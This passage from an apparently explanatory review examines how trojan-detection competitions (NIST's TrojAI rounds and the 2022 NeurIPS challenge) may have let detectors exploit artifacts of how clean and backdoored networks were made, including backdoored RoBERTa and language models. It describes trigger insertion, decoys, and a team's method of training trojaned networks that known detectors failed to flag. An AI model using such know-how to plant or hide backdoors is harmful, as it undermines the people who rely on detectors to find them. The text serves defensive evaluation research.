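Rounds 12 and 17 were both about malware, so a change of subject does not explain why the effects of tanh and depth reversed between them. For rounds 10 and 13, Reese and colleagues suggest that the results for performance may conflict because it was measured on different sets of images. They say that other contradictions could reflect changes in the detectors or in how the organisers balanced the data.

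The findings reported for Round 4 also contradict each other. According to the discussion of results, trojans were harder to detect when more of the training images contained the trigger, but the summary lists a low share of such images as the difficult case. The researchers had to infer the direction of the effect in that round from plots that mainly show its size.

No general rule, such as "longer training hides trojans", holds across these comparisons. Individual rounds could still have contained an artifact, since organisers could have trained the trojaned networks for longer in one round and the clean ones for longer in the next.

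### How reliable the figures are

The study's tables list more "models" than there were networks. The total for round 12 is 14,400, because the researchers counted each of 120 networks once for each of 120 detectors. The 2,280 "models" with seven or more layers are therefore 19 networks. The report gives the accuracy on them as 83.1%, plus or minus 1.5 points. That margin would be right for 2,280 independent results, but detectors often fail on the same networks. If they all failed on exactly the same ones, the margin would be about 17 points. The true uncertainty is between these two margins.

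A few conclusions rest on very little data. The report says that trojans in round 17 were harder to detect when less than half of the data was poisoned. This is based on only 20 results, 12 of them correct, and 20 detectors would produce that many on a single network. In round 9, networks trained for 26 or more epochs seem to have been the easiest, at 97%, but there were only about three of them.

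The trees' scores may also overstate how well they predicted. The researchers rated each tree by its F1 score, which is 100% if the tree always predicted correctly whether the detector would be right, and the average was 95% or more in most rounds. But they put no limit on the trees' depth, and they apparently scored the trees on data that included networks used to fit them. A deep tree can memorise the networks it is fitted to. If a tree memorised four-fifths of the networks and predicted success for the rest, its predictions for a detector with 84% accuracy would be right for about 97% of the networks, even though it had learned nothing that applied to new ones.

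In round 16, on game-playing agents, the trees averaged 53%, and the researchers drew no conclusions from them. That round had seven usable settings for 296 networks, so many networks probably shared the same combination, which makes memorising harder. The small number of settings can't be the only reason for the low score, since trees with nine settings scored 100% in round 24. But those nine included measured success rates, which can identify a network almost as well as its name.

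A more basic problem is that the researchers had only about 300 networks, or 0.00003% of the roughly 900 million combinations that the usable settings in round 4 allowed. A small sample can be informative if it is well balanced, but this one was not. The organisers did not control the amounts of fog and rain in the pictures until a later round, and high values were rare in this one. The sample also included networks with 75 or 95 classes, which another experiment had added while keeping most other settings fixed. Without these, the Purdue detectors were more sensitive for networks with few classes, and SRI's for networks with many.

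The researchers wrote software that picks combinations to fill such gaps, but each new image network takes 5 to 10 hours to train on a powerful processor. Doubling the round 4 sample would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours.

In the same report, a team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used Tetrad, a program that searches data for likely causes and effects, to look for settings that influenced detectors' scores. The team found a possible link between the best detector's scores and adversarial training in rounds 4 and 6, although the decision trees had found no effect of the adversarial training method in round 6. The two analyses agreed better on triggers in round 4, where trojaned networks with two triggers were easier to detect than those with one. The Johns Hopkins team analysed only trojaned networks, so its results can suggest what makes a trojan harder to find, but revealing a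 shortcut cue would require clean networks for comparison.

### Sensitivity and leakage

A detector is sensitive to a training setting if its accuracy depends on that setting. A setting leaks the label if some of its values are more common among trojaned networks than among clean ones, so that a detector can use the setting to guess whether a network is trojaned. Either can occur without the other.

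In the invented competition described earlier, the organisers trained 80 of 100 trojaned networks for 20 epochs and 80 of 100 clean ones for 10. The detector labels every network trained for 20 epochs as trojaned.

| | 20 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned networks classified correctly | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Clean networks classified correctly | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 |
| Accuracy on all networks | 80% | 80% |

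This detector uses only the length of training, yet its accuracy is the same for both lengths. Accuracy comparisons like those in the NIST study would therefore show no difference, though the Shapley values might show the pattern if the tree also had a setting that reveals the label, such as the number of triggers. The rounds in which architecture and source data made no difference are therefore weak evidence that detectors were not using them.

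Now suppose that the organisers train 50 clean and 50 trojaned networks for 10 epochs, and the same numbers for 20 epochs, and that a trojan is harder to find after longer training. A detector might be right on 94% of the networks trained for 10 epochs and 75% of those trained for 20. Its accuracy is as uneven as in round 10, but the length of training doesn't leak the label, because each length has as many clean networks as trojaned ones.

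To find out whether a training setting leaks the label, a researcher needs to count the clean and trojaned networks with each value of the setting, then measure the detector's errors in each group. The counts show whether the setting could help a detector guess the label, and the errors show whether the detector behaves as if it were guessing that way. If it is, it will flag too many clean networks that have the value typical of trojaned ones, and miss too many trojaned networks that have the value typical of clean ones. If a value only makes trojans harder to find, the detector will miss more trojaned networks with that value but won't flag fewer clean ones.

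Even both signs together would not be conclusive, because longer training could leave clean networks with natural weaknesses that resemble trojans. A detector would then raise false alarms on those networks without having learned a shortcut from the labels.

### What the study's own tables can add

The NIST study does not give the detectors' average accuracy separately for trojaned and clean networks, but it can be calculated from the rows that cover only one group. For example, the rows for trigger size cover only trojaned networks, because clean networks have no trigger.

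| Round | Right on trojaned networks | Right on clean networks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (sentiment) | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| 10 (object detection) | 79.8% | 87.1% |
| 12 (PDF malware) | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| 15 (question answering) | 76.5% | 89.8% |
| 17 (Android malware) | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 22 (Windows malware) | 82.7% | 27.7% |

In round 22, the detectors called most networks trojaned, whatever their label. The study's comparisons for that round are therefore hard to trust, because any group with more trojaned networks will appear easier to classify. For example, the detectors were right on 61% of networks with a learning rate below 0.001 and 50% of the others. If 132 of the 218 networks with a low learning rate were trojaned, and 99 of the 244 with a high one, that difference alone would produce the gap in accuracy. The learning rate would then be correlated with the label but have no effect on how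 hard any network was to classify. The published table is equally consistent with this explanation and with a real effect on difficulty.

By the same arithmetic, an uneven mix of clean and trojaned networks cannot fully explain the gaps in the rounds where they were largest. In round 10, the detectors' accuracy on clean and trojaned networks differed by only 7 points. Even if every network with four or more epochs had been trojaned and every other network clean, the gap would have been 7 points, but it was nearly 20. In round 12, the mix could explain less than 1 point of the 8-point gap between tanh and the other activations. The detectors must have behaved differently on the networks being compared, either because some networks were harder or because the setting itself affected what the detectors flagged.

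The study reports that detectors were 67% accurate on round 10 networks with a trojan that changes an object's label, and 89% accurate on all others, which include every clean network. The detectors were right on about 93% of the other trojaned networks, so the difference between kinds of trojan was larger than the published comparison suggests.

### What the public records allow

Anyone can do the first half of the check for many rounds, because their settings and labels are public. For each training network in round 13, NIST provides one file with the label, one with the full configuration and one with statistics from every epoch. A spreadsheet, METADATA.csv, collects the settings for the whole set. With these files, a researcher can count how many clean and trojaned networks have each batch size, or compare the two groups' training lengths.

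Some of the networks once withheld from entrants are now public too, including the round 4 test set, the 144 networks of the round 10 test set and the 120 networks of the round 12 holdout set. Even where a test set is unavailable, the training set can be a good guide to systematic imbalances. In round 3, for instance, NIST drew the test and training networks from the same generating distribution.

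The second half needs a detector's answer for each network, which the leaderboard doesn't provide. NIST publishes summary scores for each submission, such as its cross-entropy and AUC, and these don't show which networks the detector got wrong. The sensitivity study had the individual answers, so it could have split its accuracy figures by label. A team that still has a working detector can also run it on the published test networks and fill in the table.

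This check can find only differences that the organisers recorded. A counter left in a file, like the one named in the 2022 challenge's new rule, would not appear in a table of training settings unless someone had listed it.

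## What did organisers do to keep such cues out?

NIST has these records because it ran its rounds as designed experiments, varying a few chosen factors and looking for an effect. Its aim was to learn what makes a trojan hard to find, but this kind of design can also remove shortcuts, because a setting that varies by plan across all the models is less likely to end up mostly in the clean or the trojaned group.

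### Planning which settings vary

Round 1 had three planned factors: the network's design (three options), the size of the trigger (about 6% or 20% of the sign), and the share of images in the target class that the organisers poisoned (about 10% or 50%). Clean networks have no trigger, so of the three, only the design could have revealed whether a network was trojaned. NIST plotted detectors' cross-entropy against all three factors and saw no clear pattern. This suggests that none of them made trojans much harder to find, but it can't rule out leakage.

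For Round 2, NIST controlled the number of classes, the type of trigger and the number of classes the trigger affected. It no longer controlled the network's design and only recorded it, even though the number of designs had risen from three to more than 20. There were about 50 training networks per design, so if chance alone decided which were trojaned, each design's trojaned share would typically be 7 percentage points away from half.

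Chance imbalances in which designs were trojaned would help a detector only if they carried over to the test set, which depends on how NIST made it. NIST describes the test networks as a different dataset drawn from an identical distribution, in which case the imbalances would not carry over. Reese and colleagues instead say the organisers built a set of networks and then split it in three, in which case the imbalances would carry over. Even then, a detector that knew which designs were more often trojaned would be right only about 55% of the time.

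Rain and fog in the training pictures were also listed as uncontrolled. In Round 2, half of the networks were trained without rain. For the others, NIST drew the probability of rain from a skewed distribution with an average of 9%, and it treated fog the same way. Under this rule, about one network in 20 has a rain probability above 20%.

Rain and fog were still uncontrolled in the February 2021 round, so they could have differed between clean and trojaned networks by chance, but they would have made a weak shortcut. Suppose a test set has 144 networks in each group, and 10 of the trojaned ones and 5 of the clean ones have heavy rain. A detector that used only the rain would have an AUC of 0.52.

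The lack of control did more harm to the study of what makes detection difficult. Detectors' accuracy seemed to vary with rain and fog, but too few networks had much of either for Reese and colleagues to draw a conclusion. By the September 2022 image round, the organisers controlled both settings, and the effects were small. Detectors were right on 86.7% of networks with a fog probability of 2% or less and on 83.9% of the others. For rain, with a cutoff of 4%, the figures were 85.5% and 83.1%. Reese and colleagues trust their conclusions about this round more because its networks were better balanced.

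Organisers can plan to balance only the factors they choose. In the March 2021 text round, described in NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*, they used early stopping for every network, so they could not have balanced training length in advance.

### High accuracy and adversarial training

The organisers also tried to make the networks' ordinary weaknesses rarer. In each of the first three rounds, the networks were more than 99% accurate, which left little room for clean and trojaned networks to differ in their everyday mistakes. The March 2021 round left much more room, because its networks needed to be only 80% accurate.

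Accuracy targets don't control how well networks resist adversarial examples, so NIST added adversarial training in Round 3. It used two training methods and planned how strongly to alter the images (by up to 4, 8 or 16 levels on a brightness scale of 255) and what share of batches to alter (10% or 30%). For one method, it also varied the number of steps used to find each alteration. Varying the strength by plan makes it less likely that clean and trojaned networks will differ in their resistance.

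Adversarial training, which may itself have added to detectors' false alarms, was less suited to text, because a program can't change a word slightly as it can a pixel. In March 2021, the organisers therefore altered the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a piece of text inside the network. NIST regarded this as a way to add variety to the training data, not as a defence against adversarial text. Since it did not know how this would affect trojan detection, it left some networks without adversarial training for comparison.

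### Triggers that do nothing

A network that learns to answer "speed limit" whenever it sees a red polygon has learned to treat the polygon as another kind of sign. The organisers wanted a narrower trojan, in which the polygon changes the answer only on stop signs, for example. They therefore also trained the network on decoys, which were other signs that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels.

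These decoys became more varied in Round 4, which opened in December 2020, although its dataset is named after February 2021. In *Round4 Is Now Live*, TrojAI (2020) announced that a network could now have several triggers and that a trigger could have conditions, such as a place or colour. The organisers could then use the same shape in the wrong place or colour as a decoy.

Decoys remove one by-product of inserting a trojan, a strong reaction to the patch wherever it appears. But they create a new artifact if the clean networks are trained without them. Reese and colleagues describe decoys as a way of teaching a network its trojan, so it is unclear how often clean networks were trained on them too.

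Text triggers needed a different check because a word's meaning can change a clean network's answer. In the March 2021 round, networks classified reviews as positive or negative, so a trigger such as "terrible" would have affected clean networks too. The triggers included "^", "cromulent" and the sentence "I watched an 8D movie." NIST tried each one on 100 clean networks, comparing their answers with and without it, to make sure it was neutral. If a trigger had worked on every network, the "trojaned" label would have been meaningless.

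### Sealing the test set

TrojAI's entrants did not receive the test networks during a round. Each team packed its detector and the software needed to run it into a single file, called a container, and sent it to NIST. NIST copied the container to a virtual machine, cut off the machine's network connection, ran the detector in isolation from other runs, and published the scores.

The organisers kept the test networks sealed instead of sending them out without labels and asking for predictions. Reese and colleagues explain that releasing them would have allowed people to study the networks by hand, while the programme wanted tools that work automatically. Sealing also kept entrants from learning about the trojans by trying inputs on the test networks. For debugging, teams had a separate server with two of the public training networks in the early rounds and ten in March 2021. Some information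 could still get out, because teams received logs of their runs and a program could in principle have recorded details of the networks it examined.

Sealing the test set does not protect against an artifact that it shares with the training set. In the invented competition, the organisers made both sets in the same way, so a classifier can learn the effect of training length from the public networks and use it to classify the sealed ones at NIST.

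Sealing the test set can delay the discovery of an artifact. Entrants in the 2022 challenge downloaded the networks and submitted predictions, and one of them found the loophole in the validation set. TrojAI's entrants could have found an artifact in their training networks, but not one that existed only in the test set.

TrojAI also required official submissions to include a way to retrain the detector on a new population of similar networks. NIST can then test a method on networks made in another way without relying on its developers. But if the new population has its own artifact, the detector may learn that instead.

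### Limiting submissions

TrojAI limited each team to about one submission every 12 hours to reduce how far teams could tune their detectors to the test set. This still allows about 60 submissions a month.

A team could also use the leaderboard to search for artifacts. For example, it could submit a program that ranks networks by file size and see whether the AUC differs from 0.5. On a test set of 50 clean and 50 trojaned networks, the AUC of a useless feature typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.06, so the best of 60 useless features would reach about 0.63 by luck. A holdout set exposes such flukes, because the feature's AUC will probably fall back towards 0.5 there. But if file size really differs between clean and trojaned networks in all three sets, it will still separate them in the holdout set.

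Some evidence suggests that repeated submissions did not distort TrojAI's scores. The organisers ran detectors submitted to the February 2021 round on its training, test and holdout sets. Reese and colleagues show results for three groups of submissions, in which detectors often did better on the training networks, a sign of overfitting. For instance, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training set and poorly on the other two. But no group did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, as it would have if it had tuned its detectors to the leaderboard.

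### Releasing fewer training networks

The organisers limited learned shortcuts most directly by releasing fewer labelled networks, as these rounds from Reese and colleagues' list of datasets show.

| Round | Task | Training networks | Test networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Images | 1,000 | 100 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | 1,656 | 504 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | 48 | 480 |
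| September 2022 | Images | 288 | 216 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic | 48 | 48 |
| March 2024 | Network traffic | 384 | 48 |
| October 2024 | Language models | 11 | 136 |

The decline was not steady, but some later rounds released just one clean and one trojaned network. The organisers wanted detectors that would work in many settings and that a user could adjust with very few examples.

A small training set makes a weak artifact harder to learn. Suppose 60% of the trojaned networks and 40% of the clean ones have a high learning rate. With 500 networks in each group, the difference of 20 percentage points is more than six times its standard error, so a classifier can easily tell it from chance. With 24 in each group, it is only 1.4 times its standard error, and many uninformative settings will show differences just as large by chance.

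With only one clean and one trojaned network, a classifier can't learn how common any feature is among clean or trojaned networks. If the two differ in 15 training settings, each of those settings separates them as perfectly as the trojan does, so the classifier can't distinguish the trojan from the other differences. Teams therefore have to decide in advance what to look for, based on an understanding of trojans, experience from earlier rounds or networks they have trained themselves.

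The artifact may still be in the test set, though, and a detector can benefit from it without learning it from labels. For example, if the organisers had trained the trojaned models for longer, a detector that ranks models by how far they have moved from the public model would score too high, even without a training set. A team could also learn about an artifact in one round and use it in the next if the organisers had not changed their methods.

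### The contaminated round

The March 2021 round failed. Reese and colleagues say it was "solved immediately", and some of its supposedly clean networks had triggers.

This round may have been so easy because it had more training networks than any other. Another possible reason is that the organisers left the large language models that produced the embeddings unchanged, so every trojan had to be in a small classifier on top. With two classifier designs and three language models, there were about 276 training networks per combination. The linear method that Huster's team later developed generally needs only about 50. None of this shows whether the successful detectors found trojans or an artifact.

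NIST's erratum says that the networks were "contaminated during dataset packaging" and lists them by number.

| Set | Networks | Labelled clean | Of these, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,656 | 828 | 158 (19%) |
| Test | 504 | 252 | 47 (19%) |
| Holdout | 504 | 252 | 38 (15%) |

The figures for networks labelled clean rest on the assumption that exactly half of each set was clean. The erratum does not give the cause, but packaging normally comes after training, so the organisers may have put trojaned networks into folders meant for clean ones.

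With these labels, a detector that made no mistakes would have had an AUC of 0.91, because it would have flagged the 47 contaminated test networks along with the 252 that were meant to be trojaned. It could still have achieved a cross-entropy of 0.26, well below the first round's threshold of 0.3465, by giving every flagged network an 84% probability of being labelled trojaned and every other network 0%. The contamination therefore did not prevent teams from solving the round.

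The contamination offers a way to check for shortcuts. An AUC well above 0.91 on the original labels would mean that a detector could tell the contaminated networks from the intentionally trojaned ones. The presence of a trigger isn't enough to separate them, so the detector would have to be using some other difference, perhaps in the files themselves or in how well the two kinds of trojan worked. The holdout set would not have revealed the contamination, because it was contaminated too.

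NIST did not repair the round, and its official data record advises researchers to ignore the March networks and use those of the next round, which had the same task. According to *Round6 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2021), the organisers opened that next round on 22 March and withdrew it about three hours later because of a bug in the dataset. They generated new networks and reopened the round two days later, with slightly different source data, a wider range of designs and only 48 training networks.

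NIST initially reported four mislabelled networks in the first round, but the dataset's documentation now lists six, with four in the training set and two in the test set.

### Network addresses

In the network-traffic round of February 2024, neural networks could classify connections by the machines' addresses alone. Each neural network read the first 784 bytes of a connection, arranged as a 28 × 28 image. The normal traffic came from applications such as Gmail and Skype, and the rest came from known botnets.

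These bytes include MAC addresses, which identify network hardware, and IP addresses, which identify machines on the internet. The organisers randomised both for the March 2024 round and otherwise kept the same task, source data, network designs and poisoning methods.

Clean and trojaned networks could both use this shortcut, so it did not directly reveal which were trojaned, but it could have done so indirectly. The organisers put triggers only in the payload, the part of a packet that carries its content, because changing the headers could have made the packet invalid. A clean network could therefore rely on addresses and ignore the payload, while a trojaned one had to process the payload to detect its trigger. A detector might have separated the two groups by whether a network used the payload at all, though nobody has shown that any detector did. Randomising the addresses would reduce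 this difference between the groups, since every network would then have to use other information.

In the March round, only one team had detectors good enough for the sensitivity study, even after the researchers lowered their standards. Those three detectors had an average AUC of 0.81. The difficulty of this round doesn't show that the addresses had made the February round easier, because the organisers had also increased the training set from 48 to 384 networks, and different detectors may have taken part. To isolate the effect of the addresses, researchers would have to run the same detectors on networks that differed only in the addresses.

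### How the 2022 challenge matched its networks

The organisers of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge kept most settings fixed. Mazeika and colleagues divided the detection track's networks evenly, with 250 for each combination of set and image dataset. If half the networks in each combination were trojaned, neither the dataset nor the single network design used for it could help tell trojaned networks from clean ones.

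They also randomised each trojan's trigger and the class it produced. In half of the trojaned networks, the trigger was a small patch with its own random pattern, size and position. In the other half, it was a random pattern blended into the whole image.

The two groups were trained differently, however, because each trojaned network began as a fully trained clean one. The organisers then trained it further, penalising differences from clean networks. They also trained it to behave normally on inputs with the wrong trigger, which served the same purpose as TrojAI's decoys. The paper does not mention a matching extra stage for the clean networks. If they had none, every trojaned network differed from every clean one in its training history as well as in having a trojan.

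Mazeika and colleagues compared the entries with three existing detectors. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which search for triggers, had AUCs of 73.7% and 62.9%. MNTD, which had an AUC of 63.4%, learns a set of test inputs and classifies each network by its outputs on them. It can therefore detect any difference in how clean and trojaned networks behave, including one unrelated to trojans. None of the three classifies a network from summary statistics of its weights or from leftovers such as the batch counter.

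Entrants found these gaps. One noticed the loophole, probably in the files. The winning team, Exness, computed simple statistics for each layer's weights and trained simple models on them, which worked very well for three of the four image datasets. If the organisers had tried such a detector before the competition, they would have known how easily clean and trojaned networks could be separated and could have looked for the reason.

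The organisers were surprised that reading the weights worked so well, and took this as a sign that inserting a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights may be hard. Extra training might have left that mark instead, and the detection scores fit either explanation. The paper does not discuss this possibility or mention the loophole. The closest it comes is acknowledging the scoring flaw in the track where entrants made their own trojans.

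That track also shows that two groups of networks can differ even when known detectors fail to separate them. A team called NJUST had found a way to make trojaned networks on which the best of the track's three detectors scored only 52.6%. For the final round, the organisers used this method to train 500 trojaned networks and compared them with 500 clean ones. Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS scored between 49.0% and 60.3%, but two teams built new detectors that scored 100%. NJUST's method had matched the two groups only on what the old detectors measured.

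### Two ways to control a dataset

| | TrojAI | 2022 challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Many, varied and recorded | Few, mostly fixed |
| Starting weights | Random where feasible, otherwise a public model | Trojaned networks started from clean ones |
| Test networks | Sealed at NIST | Available to entrants without labels |
| Overfitting | A submission about every 12 hours, plus a holdout set | Five test submissions in total |
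| Labelled networks | From more than 1,000 down to two | 1,000 |
| Own trojaned networks | Teams could use them | Not allowed |

The variety of TrojAI's networks makes shortcuts harder to use. When networks differ in design, data, number of classes and adversarial training, the effect of a few extra epochs is hard to detect. Outsiders can also use the records to check for imbalances. But each additional setting is another way the clean and trojaned groups can differ, and the organisers had too few networks to balance all the settings.

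Closely matching the clean and trojaned networks leaves fewer possible artifacts but makes any that remain easier to detect. If all 250 networks in a set have the same design and training data, little else varies, so even a small shift in the weights can separate the two groups. The effects of a real trojan also become easier to detect, so a very high score in such a competition is hard to interpret unless the organisers also matched the training history.

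The organisers added to this problem by banning teams from training their own trojaned networks, so that teams with more computing power would not have an advantage. A team that trains its own clean and trojaned networks is unlikely to reproduce the organisers' artifacts exactly, so its detector is more likely to learn something about trojans. In the 2022 challenge, any detector trained on labelled trojaned networks had to use the organisers' own. The organisers did require the winning teams to share their code and checked it by hand. Such a check can catch a program that reads a batch counter, but not a classifier that has learned the effects of extra training from the weights.

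The organisers could easily have added the missing control by giving the clean networks the same extra training, with the same penalties and number of steps, but with correct labels on every image that contained a trigger. They could have used the same triggers, so that only the labels differed between the two groups. TrojAI came closer to this in its llm-pretrain-apr2024 round, where it fine-tuned the clean models too.

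## How can a trace of the trojan be told from a by-product of how the set was made?

A holdout set can't show that a detector relies on an artifact of the organisers' methods, because the artifact is as common there as in the training and test sets.

Holdout sets do catch ordinary overfitting. TrojAI researchers showed this by combining the leading submissions from each of the first nine rounds. They used the labelled test networks to set the weight of each detector's answers, then tested the combinations on the holdout networks. In Round 8, on question answering, one combined detector had a cross-entropy of 0.33 on the test networks and 0.70 on the holdout networks, slightly worse than guessing. Over the nine rounds, the cross-entropy of this type of combination changed by an average of 60% between the two sets. The average change was 14% for the best individual submissions, whose developers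 had seen neither set.

The organisers' study of the February 2021 submissions has the same limit. Those submissions often did better on the training networks, but not clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set. After three badly overfitted attempts, the Purdue team's next submission did worse on the training networks but better on both withheld sets, and it passed the round's threshold. The team had evidently stopped relying on something peculiar to the training networks and started relying on something present in all three sets, which could have been a trace of the trojans or an artifact.

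The combined detectors also did surprisingly well in the March 2021 round, in which some of the "clean" networks had triggers. With the original labels, a detector that responded only to the presence of a trigger could not be expected to score below about 0.22 on the holdout set, by the same calculation that gave 0.26 for the test set. The best individual submissions scored 0.24, just above this limit, while the two combined detectors scored 0.15 and 0.18.

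The researchers may have corrected the labels or left out the contaminated networks before scoring, although their description of the method does not mention this. If they did neither, some detectors must have used more than the presence of a trigger to tell many of the contaminated networks from the deliberately trojaned ones. The combined detector scored 0.15 on the holdout set and 0.16 on the test set, so comparing the two sets did not reveal a problem. Comparing its answers for the 38 contaminated networks with its answers for the other 252 would show which explanation is right.

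### Running detectors on other rounds' networks

A stronger test is to run a detector on networks from a different population. TrojAI's evaluation team did this for image Rounds 2, 3 and 4 by running each round's submissions on the networks from all three. The team could not include most other rounds because a detector built for one task usually can't run on another.

The table summarises the results for three teams, from Purdue and Rutgers universities, SRI International, and the University of California San Diego (UCSD).

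| Submissions | On Round 2 networks | On Round 3 networks | On Round 4 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue–Rutgers, Round 2 | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| SRI, Round 2 | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| UCSD, Round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| SRI, Round 3 | Slightly better than UCSD | Slightly worse than UCSD | Slightly better than UCSD |
| Purdue–Rutgers, Round 3 | Good for several | Good | Poor |
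| SRI, Round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Purdue–Rutgers, Round 4 | Good for some | Fair for some | Good |

Most detectors lost much of their performance outside their own round, which could be because they had learned artifacts or because the trojans had changed. The organisers changed their methods between rounds, so an artifact from one round might be missing or reversed in the next. But even without relying on an artifact, a detector that searched for a patch that works anywhere could miss Round 4's triggers, some of which worked only in certain places or colours.

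SRI's Round 4 detectors did poorly on Rounds 2 and 3, even though the trojans in those rounds were simpler. The detectors must therefore have depended on something particular to Round 4. It could have been an artifact, a real trace of the new kinds of trigger, or a threshold that suited only that round's networks.

The later Purdue–Rutgers detectors are the best evidence in this study of a method that works across populations. However, they did well on earlier rounds, whose training networks were already public when the team built the detectors. The evaluation team expected detectors to become more general as their developers saw more kinds of network. A later round is a harder test because the developers could not have seen its networks. None of the Round 3 submissions from Purdue–Rutgers did well on Round 4, and the Round 2 submissions had only slight success on Round 3.

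The evaluation team's use of cross-entropy probably makes the losses look worse than they were, because cross-entropy depends on how confident a detector is as well as how often it is right. For example, a detector that always answers 0.9 or 0.1 and classifies 90% of the networks in its own round correctly has a cross-entropy of 0.33, which passes the threshold. If it classifies 75% correctly in another round, its cross-entropy is 0.65, close to the 0.69 for guessing. AUCs for the same runs would show how much of the loss was due only to confidence.

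NIST researchers later tried to run older detectors on the September 2022 image round, but the detectors could not load the new files because PyTorch, the software used to build the networks, had changed.

Comparisons are easier to interpret when researchers change one thing at a time. In Lelle's study of LoRA adapters, a threshold set on adapters of one rank failed on adapters of other ranks. The kind of backdoor had stayed the same, so the failure was clearly due to the adapters' design.

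### Learning from one trigger and testing on another

Huster and colleagues tested whether their linear classifier could detect trojans whose trigger was absent from its training examples. They used the 400 networks they had trained on pictures of clothing. These networks covered two designs and two triggers. One trigger was a checkerboard that changed each picture only a little in total, and the other was a watermark that changed no single pixel by much. Both triggers worked almost every time, so a difference in attack success can't explain the results.

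The team split the networks into two parts, each with half of the clean networks and all the trojaned networks with one of the triggers. It trained the classifier on one part and tested it on the other, with and without sorting each network's weights.

| Network design | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
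| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The sorted classifier must have learned something that the two trojaned groups shared and the clean networks lacked. It could not have relied on a trace unique to one trigger or on memorising particular clean networks. One would expect this if trojans leave a general mark on the weights.

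However, the two trojaned groups may have shared more than a trojan. The same team made both by poisoning training data, presumably with the same program. If the program added the poisoned pictures to the ordinary ones instead of replacing some of them, both groups would have had more training steps per epoch than the clean networks. A classifier that detected the extra steps would then work equally well on both triggers, and it could reach an AUC of 1.0 without using any trace of a trojan.

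The results for the fully connected networks suggest that a shared artifact was not the only cue. The classifier scored 1.00 when it learned from checkerboards and was tested on watermarks, but only 0.83 the other way round. If half of the networks were clean, each test involved about 50 clean and 50 trojaned networks, so chance would rarely produce such a large gap. If the classifier had used only a cue that was equally strong in both groups, it should have done equally well in both directions. When it learned from watermarks, it probably relied partly on something peculiar to them. The cue that did carry over could still have been an artifact.

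The experiment shows that this method can work on a new trigger when the rest of the process stays the same. To test whether it also works when the process changes, the team could train more of these small networks with a different program, or train the clean ones for the same number of steps as the trojaned ones.

### Changing how intensely a trojan is trained

The opposite experiment keeps the trigger and changes the training. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, or to recognise hate speech. They used three kinds of trigger (a rare word, an ordinary sentence and an unusual sentence structure) and three levels of training intensity.

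| Intensity | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Once the trojan works 70% of the time |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Once the trojan works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs |

These settings are fairly close to TrojAI's, except for the 200 epochs. In Round 9, the organisers poisoned 1% to 10% of the data and used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004.

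Yan and colleagues tested three detectors. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, search for triggers. The third, modelled on the winning entry in the 2022 challenge, is a weight classifier that passes summary statistics of each layer's weights to a random forest. The team trained this classifier on 100 networks of its own, half of them trojaned, with settings drawn from TrojAI's usual ranges.

Conservative and aggressive training each made trojans harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18 combinations of two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. The weight classifier did worst on aggressively trained networks, where its detection rate on hate speech fell from 100% to 0%.

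A detector that recognised trojans regardless of how the networks were trained would not have failed like this. The weight classifier had evidently learned what trojaned networks look like after ordinary amounts of training. Yan and colleagues plotted the classifier's inputs and found that the aggressively trained networks were far from the trojaned networks in its training set, because the aggressively trained networks' weights had moved much further from the original model's.

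If the classifier had learned that trojaned networks have had more training than clean ones, it should have confidently flagged the aggressively trained networks. A decision tree treats a network beyond the range of its training examples like the most extreme of those examples, which here would have been labelled trojaned. The classifier missed the networks, so it was not using that rule. It could have been using a different cue from how the networks were trained, or a trace of the trojan that appears only within a certain range.

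The study reports detection rates for the 18 combinations only on trojaned networks. It includes no clean networks trained at the three intensities, which would be the most helpful comparison here. If the classifier also labelled every clean network trained for 200 epochs as clean, its 0% detection rate would show only that it gives the same answer for every network trained that way. An AUC at each intensity would show whether the classifier could still rank trojaned networks above clean ones, and whether a new threshold would fix the problem.

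The two trigger-search detectors also depended on training intensity, but for reasons related to the trojan itself. They make small changes to a candidate trigger and check whether the network's output moves closer to the attacker's answer. After aggressive training, the network responded only to the exact trigger, so near misses didn't help guide the search. After conservative training, the search could approach the trigger, but the trigger was too weak to stand out. The detectors rely on a real trigger having a low loss, but in one example of conservative training, the loss on the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training.

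A fall in detection after a change in training therefore does not prove that the detector relied on an artifact, because the change may instead have made the trojan itself harder to find.

How well PICCOLO detects trojans can depend heavily on who made the networks. It detected 81% of the trojaned sentiment networks from TrojAI's Round 9, with false alarms on only 4% of the clean ones. It detected almost none of the film-review networks that Yan and colleagues trained at moderate intensity, although both sets were trained on reviews from the same collection. The two sets differed in their triggers, network designs and stopping rules, and the study does not show which of these differences lowered the detection rate.

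### Predicting the label from training settings alone

The easiest way to look for a shortcut is to give a classifier only the networks' recorded training settings. These should be settings that clean networks also have, such as the batch size, number of epochs and network design, and not the trigger size or attack success rate, which would reveal the label. If the classifier can predict which networks are trojaned, the settings leak the label.

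An AUC of 0.5 would mean the classifier had found no leak in the recorded settings. An AUC of 0.65 would mean a detector could beat chance by inferring the settings from the weights. But if the actual detector scored 0.95 on the same networks, the recorded settings would probably not explain its whole score.

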